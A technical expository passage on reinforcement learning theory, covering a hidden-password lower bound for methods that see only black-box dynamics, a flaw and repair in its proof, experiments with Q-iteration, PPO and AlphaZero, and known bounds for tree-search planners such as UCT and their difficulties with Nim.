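Final states never enter the dataset D, so all right and wrong marks in D are 0. In a final state, the record and the switch are 0, and the marks contain exactly H − 2 ones, one for each position.

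Take the final states after the choices 0, 0 and 1, 0 in the example, which are 00 10 01 0 and 00 00 11 0. Swapping the first right mark with the first wrong mark turns one into the other. The same swap does nothing to D, because both of those entries are 0 in every state there. Now let z and w be any two final states of the lock branch, and let p be the reshuffling that swaps the right mark and the wrong mark at each position where z and w differ. Then p(z) = w and p(D) = D, and the symmetry condition on F gives

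F(z, D) = F(p(z), p(D)) = F(w, D)

F therefore returns the same output for every final state at a given moment, including the rewarding one, and that output depends only on D. D holds states that are copies of the method's choices, the actions, the rewards, and earlier outputs of F, to which the same argument applies. As long as no attempt in the lock branch has earned a reward, a program without access to b could simulate the interface. It would flip the coin at the start, keep the record, give the reward in the free branch, return 0 at the end of every lock attempt, and compute F using an arbitrary final state.

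What remains is a bandit with 2^(H−2) arms, one for each possible word, of which a single one pays. A call that completes an attempt in the lock branch tests one word. Tree search can reuse the early part of an attempt and branch off late, but it still needs at least one call for each new word, so K calls test at most K words. A policy is optimal only if it plays b whenever the lock branch comes up, which means that the word it plays is the method's final guess. By the bandit bound, the average failure probability over all words is at least

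1 − (K + 1)/2^(H−2)

This is at least 1/3 whenever K + 1 is at most 2^H/6, which is true of any method with o(2^H) calls once H is large enough.

The theorem guarantees only one hard problem for each method, but the bound also shows that hard problems are common. At H = 50 there are about 2.8 × 10^14 words, and a method that makes a billion calls fails with a probability above 99.999 per cent on average over all of them, so nearly every problem of that horizon is hard for it.

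### Why the marks come in pairs

The proof uses two entries for each choice because one entry recording whether the choice was right would not be enough against Pinon's broader class. The older hard family of Sun and colleagues used one entry, with a 2 for each mismatch. A function that counts the 2s in a state there treats all coordinates alike, so it satisfies the symmetry condition. A method could use this function to learn how many choices were wrong, which would let it open the lock in about H tries.

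The paired marks close this loophole. The final state contains H − 2 ones however many choices are right, so counting them reveals nothing. The information lies only in *which* coordinates hold the ones, and a symmetric F can use that only if D distinguishes those coordinates. D does not distinguish them, because they are always zero in D.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) uses the same device for supervised learning. The task is to classify a row of d pixels, two of which are lit, by whether the lit pixels are adjacent or have one dark pixel between them. Suppose that a test image lights pixels 500 and 501, and that no training image lights 501 or 502. Swapping 501 and 502 leaves the training data unchanged but turns the test image into one with the opposite label. A learner that treats all pixels alike cannot classify both images correctly.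 Such a learner needs at least d/10 examples to reach an error rate of one in eight with probability 7/8, while a small convolutional network needs at most five to make no errors with the same probability. For 1,000 pixels, that is at least 100 examples compared with at most five.

That gap grows only in proportion to d, because each new training image lights two pixels and enough images will eventually cover the row. In the reinforcement learning problems, the coordinates that matter are zero in every transition the method can collect, however many it adds to D.

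### States that no attempt can reach

The argument as Pinon wrote it has a gap. The swap leaves D unchanged only if the marks are zero in every state in D. They are zero in every non-final state that an attempt can pass through. But the interface also has a function that accepts a state from the method and returns a reference number for it. A planner needs this function to start its search from its current state. In the thesis, the set of states contains every step counter combined with every list of real numbers of the right length, and no rule prevents a method from submitting a state that no attempt could produce.

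In the example with H = 4, a method could use this by requesting a transition from an invented state whose seven numbers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 1, with the step counter at 1. The interface stores this state as the first entry in D. Its seven numbers are all different, so they can label the coordinates. The method then chooses an F that sorts the numbers in the first entry of D from smallest to largest and returns the coordinates of s in the corresponding order. Reshuffling s and D together moves the labels with the coordinates, so the output stays the same and F satisfies the symmetry condition. But F now returns the entire contents of any state, so after one failed attempt in the lock branch, the method can read the marks and work out b.

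This takes little more than H calls on average, so the second half of the theorem is false if we take the definition literally. We can fix this by having the interface accept only states that some attempt can reach. Submitting a final state then does no harm, because the interface makes no transition from a final state and never adds one to D. In the preprint, Pinon and colleagues required only that the set of states be "contained in" the set of all such lists, so we can take it to be the reachable states, and the proof works. The definition in the thesis no longer allows this choice.

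The restriction does not affect the familiar algorithms. In their translations, fitted Q-iteration and the actor-critic method never submit a state of their own during training, and tree search submits only the state in which it has to act. However, many simulators can start from any configuration the user enters, and a designer might want a planner that uses this. The repaired theorem would not cover such a planner if its scoring function were built for the purpose.

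### The toy method

The method that solves these problems is a short one. Pinon based it on hindsight relabelling, the idea of treating the state that an attempt happened to reach as if it had been the goal all along. It works like this:

1. Play N attempts with random actions and store the trajectories.
2. Among all final states seen, pick one that the agent entered with the highest reward. Call it the goal g.
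3. For each step t, collect one example from each trajectory. The input is the state at step t together with the final state of that trajectory, and the label is the action that the agent took at step t.
4. For each step t, fit a rule that predicts the action from the input.
5. To act at step t, apply the rule to the current state and g, and take the action it predicts.

The rule in step 4 multiplies a single coordinate of the input by a weight and predicts action 1 if the result is above zero. The fitting procedure chooses the coordinate and weight that give the fewest errors on the collected examples. Since all entries in these problems are 0 or 1, there are only two kinds of rule, "play 1 exactly when this entry is 1" and "always play 0".

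One coordinate is enough because each choice determines its own coordinate of the final state. In the example, the first digit of b is 0, so the agent's first choice was 1 exactly when the first wrong mark is 1. The second digit is 1, so the second choice was 1 exactly when the second right mark is 1. Every row of the table fits both rules. In the goal state, 00 11 00 0, the first wrong mark is 0 and the second right mark is 1, so the policy plays 0 and then 1, which opens the lock.

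The method can reach the goal without ever having played 0, 1 in the lock branch, because it found the goal in the free branch and learned the two rules from failures.

Pinon's proof names only the right mark as the useful coordinate, which is correct when the digit of b is 1. When the digit is 0, the right mark always predicts the wrong action, so the proof needs the wrong mark instead. The rest of the argument is the same, so the mistake is harmless.

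### How many attempts does it need?

The attempts in the free branch are noise for this method. They all end in the same state whatever the agent did, so no rule can predict their actions better than a coin flip. Half of all attempts are of this kind, and even the best rule makes errors on a quarter of all examples. For the first choice in the example, the error rates are:

| Rule: play 1 exactly when … | Errors in the lock branch | Errors in the free branch | Overall |
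|---|---|---|---|
| the first wrong mark is 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| the first right mark is 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| any other entry is 1, or never | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row holds because every other entry is independent of the first choice. The random actions are fair coin flips, so the second pair of marks, for example, depends only on the second choice. The same pattern holds at every step and every horizon, except that the two marks swap when the digit of b is 1. The correct rule has an error rate of 1/4, and every other rule has an error rate of at least 1/2.

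With enough examples, the measured error rates will show this gap. Pinon proves this using the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. For one-coordinate rules, the VC dimension grows only logarithmically with H, so the number of attempts needed grows like log(H/δ), much more slowly than the polynomial in the theorem.

A direct calculation gives actual numbers. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent observations lies far from its expected value. Here it implies that, over N attempts, any particular rival does at least as well as the correct rule with probability at most e^(−N/32). The two states in the input have 6H − 10 entries in total, so there are 6H − 10 rivals at each step (the rule "always play 0" takes the place of the correct one in the count). H − 2 steps matter. Adding up all the ways to go wrong, the method learns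 a bad rule somewhere with probability at most

(H − 2)(6H − 10) × e^(−N/32)

For H = 50, this is below 2.5 per cent when N is 424. The samples must also include the rewarding state, but the probability that all 424 attempts miss the free branch is negligible, at 2^(−424). Testing all 291 rules on 424 examples at each of 48 steps takes about six million comparisons. The toy method draws about 21,000 transitions in all, while the bound implies that a black-box dynamics method at the same horizon must make around 1.9 × 10^14 calls before its average failure rate can fall to one third.

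This efficiency depends on the learner generalising from one final state to another. A learner that only memorised which action followed from each pair of current state and final state would need exponentially many attempts, like the black-box methods. To act in the lock branch, it would have to look up the goal state together with a switch of 1, and that combination occurs in the data only if a random attempt has already opened the lock. The one-coordinate rules work because a rule that is correct for the failed final states is also correct for the goal, which the learner has rarely or never seen at the end of the lock branch. Pinon chose such a restricted set of rules to keep the proof manageable, and whether a neural network generalises in the same way has to be tested by experiment.

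Pinon doesn't present the toy method as a serious proposal for reinforcement learning in general. It explores only by random play, can aim only for a final state, and goes wrong in environments where luck plays a larger part, because it attributes outcomes to actions that did not cause them. In the hard problems, the only source of luck is the coin flip at the start, which adds the same amount of noise to every rule.

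### Running both methods

Pinon derives a corollary that for any method A in the black-box dynamics class that runs in time polynomial in H, there is another method, B, that dominates it up to a tolerance ε. The user chooses ε between 0 and 1, and B runs in time polynomial in H and 1/ε. On every problem, B's average total reward is at least A's minus ε, and on at least one problem it is higher than A's by 1/12 or more.

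B runs the toy method and then A, getting a policy from each. It tests both policies on fresh attempts and returns the one with the higher measured reward. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so the number of test attempts needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with (H/ε)², which is still polynomial.

The figure of 1/12 comes from the hard family. On the worst word for A, the policy that A returns plays b with probability at most 2/3. Since the free branch always gives reward 1, A's average reward is at most 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 10/12. Pinon sets the accuracy of B's steps so that B returns an optimal policy, whose average reward is 1, with probability at least 11/12.

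The "domination" result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same construction would work for any two methods where each is better on some problems, as long as testing a policy takes little work. The corollary shows that adding a goal-reaching fallback to a black-box method adds at most a polynomial amount of work and a small loss ε, but it doesn't show that the fallback helps on any problem outside the hard family.

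Pinon also states a converse, that no method in the class can match the toy method to within a fixed tolerance on every problem. The claim puts no limit on the black-box method's running time, but the theorem supports it only with such a limit, because a black-box method with exponential time can try every word in the hard family.

### The parallel theorem

Pinon proves the version based on G-profiles, where the reward comes one step after the marks, with only small changes to the proof. The toy method chooses as its goal a state that gave the highest reward when the method left it, rather than when it entered it. A black-box method receives a profile of zeros for every wrong word and has to search through 2^(H−3) words.

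## What happened when the algorithms were run on the hard problems?

The theorem assumes a learner that treats all coordinates alike, which a network with random starting weights does only on average. It also relies on a toy method with very restricted rules. To test whether ordinary neural networks follow the same pattern, Pinon ran five methods on the two-branch problems, at horizons from 10 to 50.

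Fitted Q-iteration, PPO and AlphaZero belong to the black-box class. The two methods outside it are the toy method with a neural network in place of the one-coordinate rules, and a planner that learns a model of the dynamics and passes it to a mathematical solver. Each method had 45 runs at each horizon, which keeps the standard deviation of a measured success rate below 7.5 percentage points. In the preprint, Pinon and colleagues had tested only Q-iteration, PPO and the goal-reaching network, with 10 runs per point, where the standard deviation can be as high as 16 points.

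### Budgets and tuning

| Method | Attempts | Horizon used for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | 50 rounds of 1,000 | 12 |
| PPO | 50 rounds of 1,000 | 17 |
| AlphaZero | 3 rounds of 1,000, plus 50 simulated transitions per state | 15 |
| Goal-reaching network | 1,000 | 45 |
| Solver-based planner | 1,000, then at most 1,000 more | none stated |

All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 or 512 units. One run of every method at every horizon, out of the 45, takes less than two days on one graphics processor. An automated search looked for the settings that gave Q-iteration, PPO and the goal-reaching network their highest success rates at the horizon in the table. Pinon adjusted the two parameters that control AlphaZero's search.

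It makes sense to tune a method at a horizon where it sometimes succeeds, because if every setting fails, there is no way to tell which is better. The horizons chosen for tuning therefore suggest how far each method could get. The settings don't seem to affect the overall result much. Between the two versions, Q-iteration got a wider network and fewer random actions, and PPO got a learning rate ten times smaller, but both still failed early.

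### A lenient test

A run counts as a success if the policy it returns reaches the rewarding state through the lock branch within 1,000 test attempts, about 500 of which enter that branch. Pinon chose this test to let the goal-reaching method explore a little.

The theorem is stricter than the test because it requires a policy that plays the hidden word every time. At H = 50, a policy that picks the correct action with probability 0.87 at each of the 48 choices opens the lock only about once in 800 attempts, yet it has nearly an even chance of passing the test. The test is easier at short horizons. An untrained policy that flips a fair coin for every action passes 86 per cent of the time at H = 10, 39 per cent at H = 12 and 0.2 per cent at H = 20. A high success rate at long horizons therefore shows that a method has learned something about the word.

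This leniency doesn't help Q-iteration, because its final policy always takes the action with the highest score and so plays the same word in all 500 attempts.

### What random search would achieve

For comparison, Pinon calculated the success rate of a method that learns almost nothing. It plays random actions for up to 50,000 attempts, and if it ever opens the lock, it copies what it did. About 25,000 attempts enter the lock branch, and each has a chance of 1 in 2^(H−2) of matching the word. The chance of at least one match is therefore

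1 − (1 − 1/2^(H−2))^25,000

At H = 17 there are 32,768 words. With 25,000 attempts, the expected number of matches is 25,000/32,768 = 0.76, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−0.76), or 53 per cent. The last column below repeats the calculation for 150,000 attempts, the total that Pinon treats as equivalent to AlphaZero's budget.

| Horizon | Possible words | 50,000 attempts | 150,000 attempts |
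|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8,192 | 95% | over 99% |
| 17 | 32,768 | 53% | 90% |
| 20 | 262,144 | 9% | 25% |
| 25 | 8.4 million | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 268 million | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Tripling the budget moves the curve by only about one and a half steps of horizon.

A black-box method could do slightly better than random search by never trying the same word twice. With 25,000 tries, it would always succeed at H = 16, which has 16,384 words, and would succeed 76 per cent of the time at H = 17. At H = 20 it would succeed 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent for random search.

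### Why the learners do no better

In the published results, Q-iteration and PPO fail quickly as the horizon grows and never do better than random search. The goal-reaching network and the planner solve the problems at much longer horizons, using far fewer attempts and no more computing time.

Both learning algorithms fail to beat guessing, even with 50,000 attempts, because they guess inefficiently. Q-iteration takes a random action one time in five, and half of those random actions match the one it would have taken anyway, so it departs from its preferred action with probability 0.1 at each choice. At H = 17, 21 per cent of its attempts in the lock branch contain no departure and 34 per cent contain exactly one. Within a round, more than half of the attempts therefore go to at most 16 of the 32,768 possible words.

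PPO starts out close to random search, but it can fail to repeat a success. Its update gives no incentive to raise an action's probability by more than a tenth of its value per round. If PPO finds the word once at H = 17 and raises each of the 15 correct probabilities from 0.5 to 0.55, the word becomes about four times as likely, but the chance of finding it again in the next round's 500 lock attempts is still only 6 per cent. Real updates can exceed this limit, but PPO isn't guaranteed to repeat a success after seeing it once, whereas the random-search baseline simply copies it.

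### How much did AlphaZero's search see?

AlphaZero made only 3,000 real attempts, but it used the true dynamics as its simulator and simulated 50 transitions for each state it passed through. Pinon's figure of 150,000 (3,000 × 50) is a fair count of the transitions.

The number of words the search tested is smaller, because a simulation tests a word only if it continues to the end of the attempt. Fifty simulated transitions, spread fairly evenly over a tree that doubles at each level, reach four or five moves ahead. So the search tests complete words only during the last few choices of an attempt, probably one or two dozen words per attempt. Over 1,500 lock attempts, that makes perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 words, close to the 25,000 tries that Q-iteration and PPO had.

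The number may be even lower. In Pinon's pseudocode, the search draws a reward for each simulated transition but carries back only the value network's score. If the actual program did the same, a simulated win would have mattered only if the value network already favoured that state. Only the 1,500 real lock attempts would then have counted, and random search with 1,500 tries succeeds 77 per cent of the time at H = 12 and 17 per cent at H = 15. The theorem covers AlphaZero either way, but AlphaZero's experimental result would be a weaker test of tree search than one would expect from the budget.

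### Do random weights give anything away?

The experiments can also test whether accidental differences between coordinates help a real learner, but PPO's results can't show whether they do. PPO trains on the states in which it acted, the actions it took and the total reward that followed, so the final state never enters its calculations. The password argument therefore applies whatever its starting weights, and PPO was certain to fail.

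In the pseudocode for the experiments, Q-iteration applies the previous round's network to every next state, including the last, and doesn't set the value of final states to zero. The score of a final state then depends on the starting weights attached to the right and wrong marks, so the learner gets some information about the hidden word, but not information it can use. Roughly, chance decides for each choice whether the network scores the right mark or the wrong one higher, so the learner is drawn towards a word unrelated to the hidden one. This is probably why Q-iteration does no better than random search even though it breaks the symmetry condition.

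### Does a neural network generalise like the toy rules?

The goal-reaching network's task is harder than the toy method's. A single network covers all time steps, taking the step number as an extra input, and it trains on 1,000 random attempts.

At H = 50, about 500 of the attempts enter the lock branch. A random word gets about 24 of the 48 choices right, and the best of the 500 probably gets about 34, so the network is never trained on a lock attempt that ends near the goal. It is trained on about 500 examples of the goal from the free branch, where the actions had no effect. To open the lock, it must not apply those examples when the switch is 1, and it must generalize from failed attempts to a final state with every mark right.

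The network succeeds at long horizons, so the toy method's efficiency doesn't depend on the one-coordinate rules. But the result is narrow, because Pinon tuned the network on the same family at H = 45, and each action in this family leaves its own separate mark on the final state. The result doesn't show how well the network would predict actions in an environment without such marks.

### Handing the model to a solver

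The planner also starts with 1,000 random attempts, but it learns to predict forwards, from the current state and action to the next state and reward. Its model consists of decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Pinon's program then does the following:

1. It translates the trees into constraints of a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables stand for the future states, actions and rewards.
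2. It asks Gurobi, a commercial solver, for the trajectory with the highest total reward that satisfies the constraints.
3. It takes the first action of that plan, observes the real next state and solves the problem again from there.
4. If the rewards reach a set threshold, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new attempts to the data, trains new trees and repeats the process.

The solver can work backwards through the constraints. If a reward requires the third right mark to be 1, and the model links that mark to the third entry of the record, the solver can determine the third choice without trying the other 2^(H−3) combinations. Tree search with the same model would still have to try words one by one.

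A model learned from random data can easily be too optimistic about rewards. Suppose the reward tree tests only the right marks. These are all 1 in the free branch, while in a lock attempt each is 1 half the time, so nine or ten tests are enough to separate the rewarded attempts from 500 failures. The solver may then plan a word that gets those nine or ten choices right and the rest wrong. Pinon deals with this by keeping the old reward trees. When a plan fails, the next tree is trained on the failure, and a new plan counts as rewarded only if it satisfies the old trees and the new one. Each failure adds conditions until the only plans left lead to the real reward.

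This works because the dynamics are almost deterministic and simple enough for decision trees to model. The model is deterministic, but that is good enough here because the only coin flip comes at the first step and the planner makes a new plan after seeing the result. Pinon presents the planner as a second demonstration that the problems are easy, not as a general-purpose method.

### Bigger budgets and bigger networks

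With 50 million attempts instead of 50,000, random search would reach its 53 per cent at H = 27 instead of H = 17.

A larger network wouldn't help PPO, because the information PPO needs never reaches the network. Q-iteration and AlphaZero do score final states, but Pinon tested them only with small, fully connected networks. Larger ones seem unlikely to help, since their initial preferences among the marks would be just as random. An architecture designed to match each mark with the choice that caused it might behave differently, but it would already contain part of the answer.

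## Can tree search fail even with a perfect simulator?

In Pinon's experiments, AlphaZero searched with the true dynamics and still failed, because its search could not use the marks on the final states. A planner with a perfect simulator can also fail when no information is hidden from it. It may need more simulated transitions than is feasible to run, or it may use the available ones on the wrong part of the tree.

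### What a simulator can buy

Planning looks hopeless when each action can lead to millions of different next states, since a full tree would need a branch for each one. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a planner can ignore almost all of them. Their algorithm, sparse sampling, chooses an action in this way:

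1. For each of the k available actions, it draws C next states from the simulator.
2. It estimates the value of each of those states by repeating the procedure from there, down to depth H. States at the bottom count as zero.
3. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the average estimate of the next states, multiplied by a discount factor γ.
4. It takes the action with the highest total.

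The algorithm needs only the average value of the possible next states, which a small sample estimates well even though it represents the full set of them poorly. The computation per decision is therefore of order (kC)^H, which does not depend on the number of states, even when there are infinitely many.

Discounting limits the depth, because rewards beyond a certain point, the effective horizon, barely affect the decision. If rewards are at most 1 and the user tolerates an error of ε, Kearns and colleagues set

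λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4 and V = 1/(1 − γ)

H = log(V/λ) / log(1/γ), rounded up

C = (V²/λ²) × (2H log(kHV²/λ²) + log(1/λ))

With two actions, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, we get λ = 0.00625, V = 2, H = 9 and C of about 27 million. The guarantee then requires (2 × 27 million)^9, or about 10^69, simulated transitions for a single decision, even though rewards lose half their value at each step. Sampling less at deeper levels reduces the running time to about its square root, which is still impractical. If the dynamics are deterministic, one sample per action is enough, and the tree has 2^9 = 512 leaves.

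The exponent is unavoidable for a planner that knows nothing else about the problem. To prove this, Kearns and colleagues use a binary tree with a reward under one randomly chosen leaf. They set the tree's depth to H = log(1/ε)/log(1/γ), so that a reward of 1 at that depth is worth exactly ε from the root. The planner has to find the leaf, which takes on the order of 2^H simulator calls. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, H is about 44 and 2^H is more than ten trillion.

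Both bounds are exponential in the horizon, but for a fixed γ, the lower bound grows like a power of 1/ε, while the upper bound grows faster than any power. Kearns and colleagues left this gap as an open problem.

The tree used to prove the bound is another version of the hidden password problem, which no method can solve quickly. The bound therefore applies to all planning methods, unless they can assume more about the problem, for example that its value function is linear in known features.

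### The UCT rule

Sparse sampling treats every branch alike, so it spends as much on bad actions as on good ones. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed a search that concentrates on the branches that look best so far. They called it UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It plays simulated attempts from the current state, one after another, and at each node it picks the action with the largest value of

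X + √(2 ln N / n)

where X is the action's average total reward so far, and n and N count the tries of the action and the visits to the node, as in AlphaZero's rule. That rule descends from this one, with a square root of N in place of the logarithm and the policy network's probability as an extra factor.

Suppose a node has had 100 visits. The search tried action 0 on 90 of them, with an average of 0.6, and action 1 on the other ten, with an average of 0.4. With the exploration bonus added, action 0 scores 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92 and action 1 scores 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the search tries action 1. If the averages stay the same, it returns to action 0 after about 25 more tries of action 1. Because the logarithm in the bonus never stops growing, the search would try every action infinitely often if it ran forever.

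Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that if UCT's bonus is scaled up by the length of the search, the probability of choosing the wrong first action goes to zero as the number of simulated attempts grows. In experiments on random game trees, UCT needed about as many attempts as alpha-beta search, the classical method in chess programs. With two moves per position and depth D, the number grew roughly like 2^(D/2). But the theorem doesn't bound how long UCT takes to settle on the right action, and random trees seldom contain traps.

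### A chain of early exits

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem that misleads the planner. The planner has two actions at each step. Action 1 continues along a chain and gives no reward until the end. Action 2 leaves the chain and gives a reward that shrinks with depth. For a chain of length D = 10, leaving at once gives 0.9, leaving one step later gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 for the last exit. Taking action 1 all ten times gives 1.

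At the first node, the search compares an exit that always gives a reward of 0.9 with a continuation that has never given more than 0.8. At the second node, the exit gives 0.8 and the continuation has given at most 0.7. An attempt reaches the end only if it chooses the worse-looking action at every node, and each time the exploration bonus has to make up for a difference of at least 1/D.

That requirement sets off a chain reaction in the visit counts. Let n be the number of visits to a node on the chain and N the number of visits to the node before it. For UCT, the bonus √(2 ln N / n) must be at least 1/D, which rearranges to

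N ≥ e^(n / 2D²)

So the number of visits to each node must be exponential in the number of visits to the next one.

In a chain of length 16, when the search first reaches the end, each node must have had at least twice as many visits as the next, because the exit at each node has always had at least as many visits as the continuation. The node two steps from the root has therefore had at least 2^13 = 8,192 visits. Dividing this by 2D² = 512 gives an exponent of 16, so the node before it has had at least e^16 visits, or about 8.9 million. Dividing by 512 again shows that the root has had at least e^17,355 visits, a number with over 7,500 digits. By comparison, a complete tree of that depth has 65,536 leaves.

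In their original proof, Coquelin and Munos mistakenly squared a bound repeatedly without also squaring the factor that reduced it at each step, and they started the recursion from a number too small to grow. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired the proof and extended it to the search rule used by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. The rule's bonus, c√N/(1 + n), where c is the constant times the policy probability, must again be at least 1/D, so N has to grow roughly like the square of n at each step up the chain. Repeated squaring gives a double exponential. The table gives a lower bound on the number of simulated attempts each rule needs to first reach the end of the chain.

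| Search rule | D = 20 | D = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search (leaves) | about 1 million | about 4.3 billion |
| UCT with √N in place of 2 ln N | no useful bound | about 10^308 |
| AlphaGo's rule, c = 2 | about 10^77 | about 10^157,826 |
| UCT | four nested exponentials | fourteen nested exponentials |

These figures follow from Orseau and Munos's general formulas. At some depths, their worked examples give larger figures than the formulas do. For the second row, they put the bound at 2^1024 for D = 25, but their formula gives 2^16, far less than exhaustive search requires.

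The result for AlphaGo's rule assumes that the policy network gives both actions equal probability and that the search uses only the average of the rewards it has received. A trained network might do better if it had learned something useful elsewhere. Training on the chain itself would probably make the search worse, since the policy network learns to imitate the search, and most of the search's attempts take the early exits.

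The trap is also easy to escape if each exit ends the attempt, because a search that never revisits a finished branch tries each of the D exits once and then reaches the end, after D + 1 attempts. Orseau and Munos point this out and suggest using an infinite tree with no final states to prevent it. The standard rules do revisit finished branches, so the bounds apply to them, but the chain is hard only because of how these rules distribute their attempts. Pinon's bound, by contrast, holds for every exploration rule, and exhaustive search comes within a constant factor of it. On the chain, UCT does far worse than exhaustive search.

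Milder traps of this kind occur in real games. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between the chess engines Stockfish 12 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy network gave the winning first move a probability of 16.5 per cent and another move 35.9 per cent, and Leela had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions. Alpha-beta search typically finds such a mate almost instantly.

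### What a guarantee costs

UCT fails on the chain because its bonus is too small. The bonus formula comes from a theorem about averages of independent draws from a fixed distribution. In a tree, the rewards below a node depend on what the search does there, which changes over time. So the average observed reward plus the bonus can stay below the node's true value for a very long time.

Coquelin and Munos corrected this with a bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, so that with high probability the score never falls below the true value. They showed that the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best path, is at most of order (1 + √2)^D × √n after n attempts, ignoring a logarithmic factor and a term that doesn't grow with n. At D = 20, this is no better than the trivial bound of 1 per attempt until n exceeds 10^15, though the tree has only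 a million leaves. Even on an easy tree, where one branch holds only zeros and the other only ones, the modified search divides its attempts almost evenly between the two for a time exponential in D.

Later planners adapt better. One is MDP-GapE, introduced in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues, 2020). It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every action it has tried. At the root, it compares the leading action with its strongest challenger and starts the next attempt with whichever is less certain. At each later step, it takes the action with the highest upper bound. It stops when the challenger's upper bound is less than ε above the leading action's lower bound.

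The cost depends on the gap, meaning how much worse the second-best first action is than the best one. With K actions and at most B possible next states, leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of simulated transitions is at most the sum, over the first actions, of

H² × B × (BK)^(H−1) / gap²

where ε replaces the gap if the gap is smaller, and the best action counts with the gap of the second-best. Take H = 10, two actions, two possible next states and ε = 0.1. By the same kind of count, sparse sampling needs about 10^13 transitions. MDP-GapE needs about 10^10 if the gap is 0.1 and about 10^8 if the gap is 1. A large gap therefore saves a lot of work, but the factor (BK)^(H−1) remains.

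TrailBlazer is designed to reduce the exponential factor itself. In *Blazing the trails before beating the path*, first presented in 2016, Grill, Valko and Munos (2026) treat the tree as alternating layers, with the planner maximising over actions in one layer and averaging over random outcomes in the next. Every request to a node specifies how much random error and systematic error the answer may contain. A maximising node first gets rough estimates and drops an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. It passes the full request on only to the surviving action. An averaging node uses no more samples than the request requires, since extra precision there would not improve the answer higher in the tree.

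If each action has at most N possible next states, TrailBlazer needs about (1/ε)^x simulated transitions, where x is the larger of 2 and log(Nκ)/log(1/γ). The number κ, which lies between 1 and the number of actions K, measures how many branches are close to optimal. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and two actions with two outcomes each, TrailBlazer needs about 4 million transitions if κ = 1 and about 10^13 if κ = 2. It therefore needs far fewer transitions when few paths are nearly as good as the best. The exponent also grows as γ approaches 1, so the number of transitions still grows exponentially with the horizon.

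Grill and colleagues describe TrailBlazer as easy to implement and numerically efficient, but Jonsson and colleagues write that it needs a very large number of recursive calls even on small problems. They also note that UCT has no comparable guarantee of finding a near-optimal action. The lower bound of Kearns and colleagues applies even to planners that have such guarantees, because it covers every method that relies only on a simulator.

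### AlphaZero and the game of Nim

AlphaZero's method has trouble with Nim, even though the game has simple rules and a known formula for perfect play. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the right move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting how many heaps have a 1 in each position. A player who leaves every count even can force a win. From heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning move is to remove the whole heap of nine, because in binary the other four heaps are made up of four ones, two twos and two fours.

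Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps, holding 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 13 counters. They distinguish a "champion", which wins from the opening position, from an "expert", which finds the right move in every legal position. They tested for champion skill by rating each version of the program on its results against earlier versions, and for expert skill by comparing the networks' outputs with the formula.

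| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Playing strength in training | Policy network's top move | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | rose quickly | far better than random | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | rose slowly | only somewhat better than random | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | stalled after about 420 rounds | close to random | about 50% |

The accuracy figures in the last column need correcting for how rare lost positions are. Zhou and Riis tested the value network on every five-heap position, and only 384 of the 3,840 are lost for the player to move. A network that rated every position as winning would also score 90 per cent. On seven heaps only about 6 per cent of positions are lost, so such a network would score about 94 per cent on a random sample, and a score of 50 per cent is well below that. The policy results are better evidence, because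 the policy has to pick a particular move.

Search did not always correct a bad policy. In the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, the only winning move takes seven counters from the last heap, but the policy network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. After 4.2 million simulations, in a game with 3,840 positions, the search had tried the winning move about nine times. The policy gave that move so little probability that it earned almost no exploration bonus. In a six-heap position where the policy was also wrong but less extreme, the search found the winning move after about 65,000 simulations, and after 4.2 million it had given that move 99.1 per cent of its visits.

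Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to the difficulty neural networks have with parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. In chess, a player who can see most of the board can usually guess who stands better, but in Nim, hiding even a small part of the position can make it impossible to evaluate. A partly correct rule is therefore little help to the network. Self-play also produces wrong labels, because a player in a winning position often loses through later mistakes. The poor networks misdirect the search, which then produces poor training data.

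Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on the five-heap board. In the first, lookup tables replaced the networks, and the policy became about twice as accurate. In the second, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The same network learned this within ten rounds of training. Together, these results make a good case that the networks are the weak point. The second is less conclusive than it looks, because that game differs from Nim in more than parity, with one simple rule that works in every position. They also used small networks and don't claim that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim.

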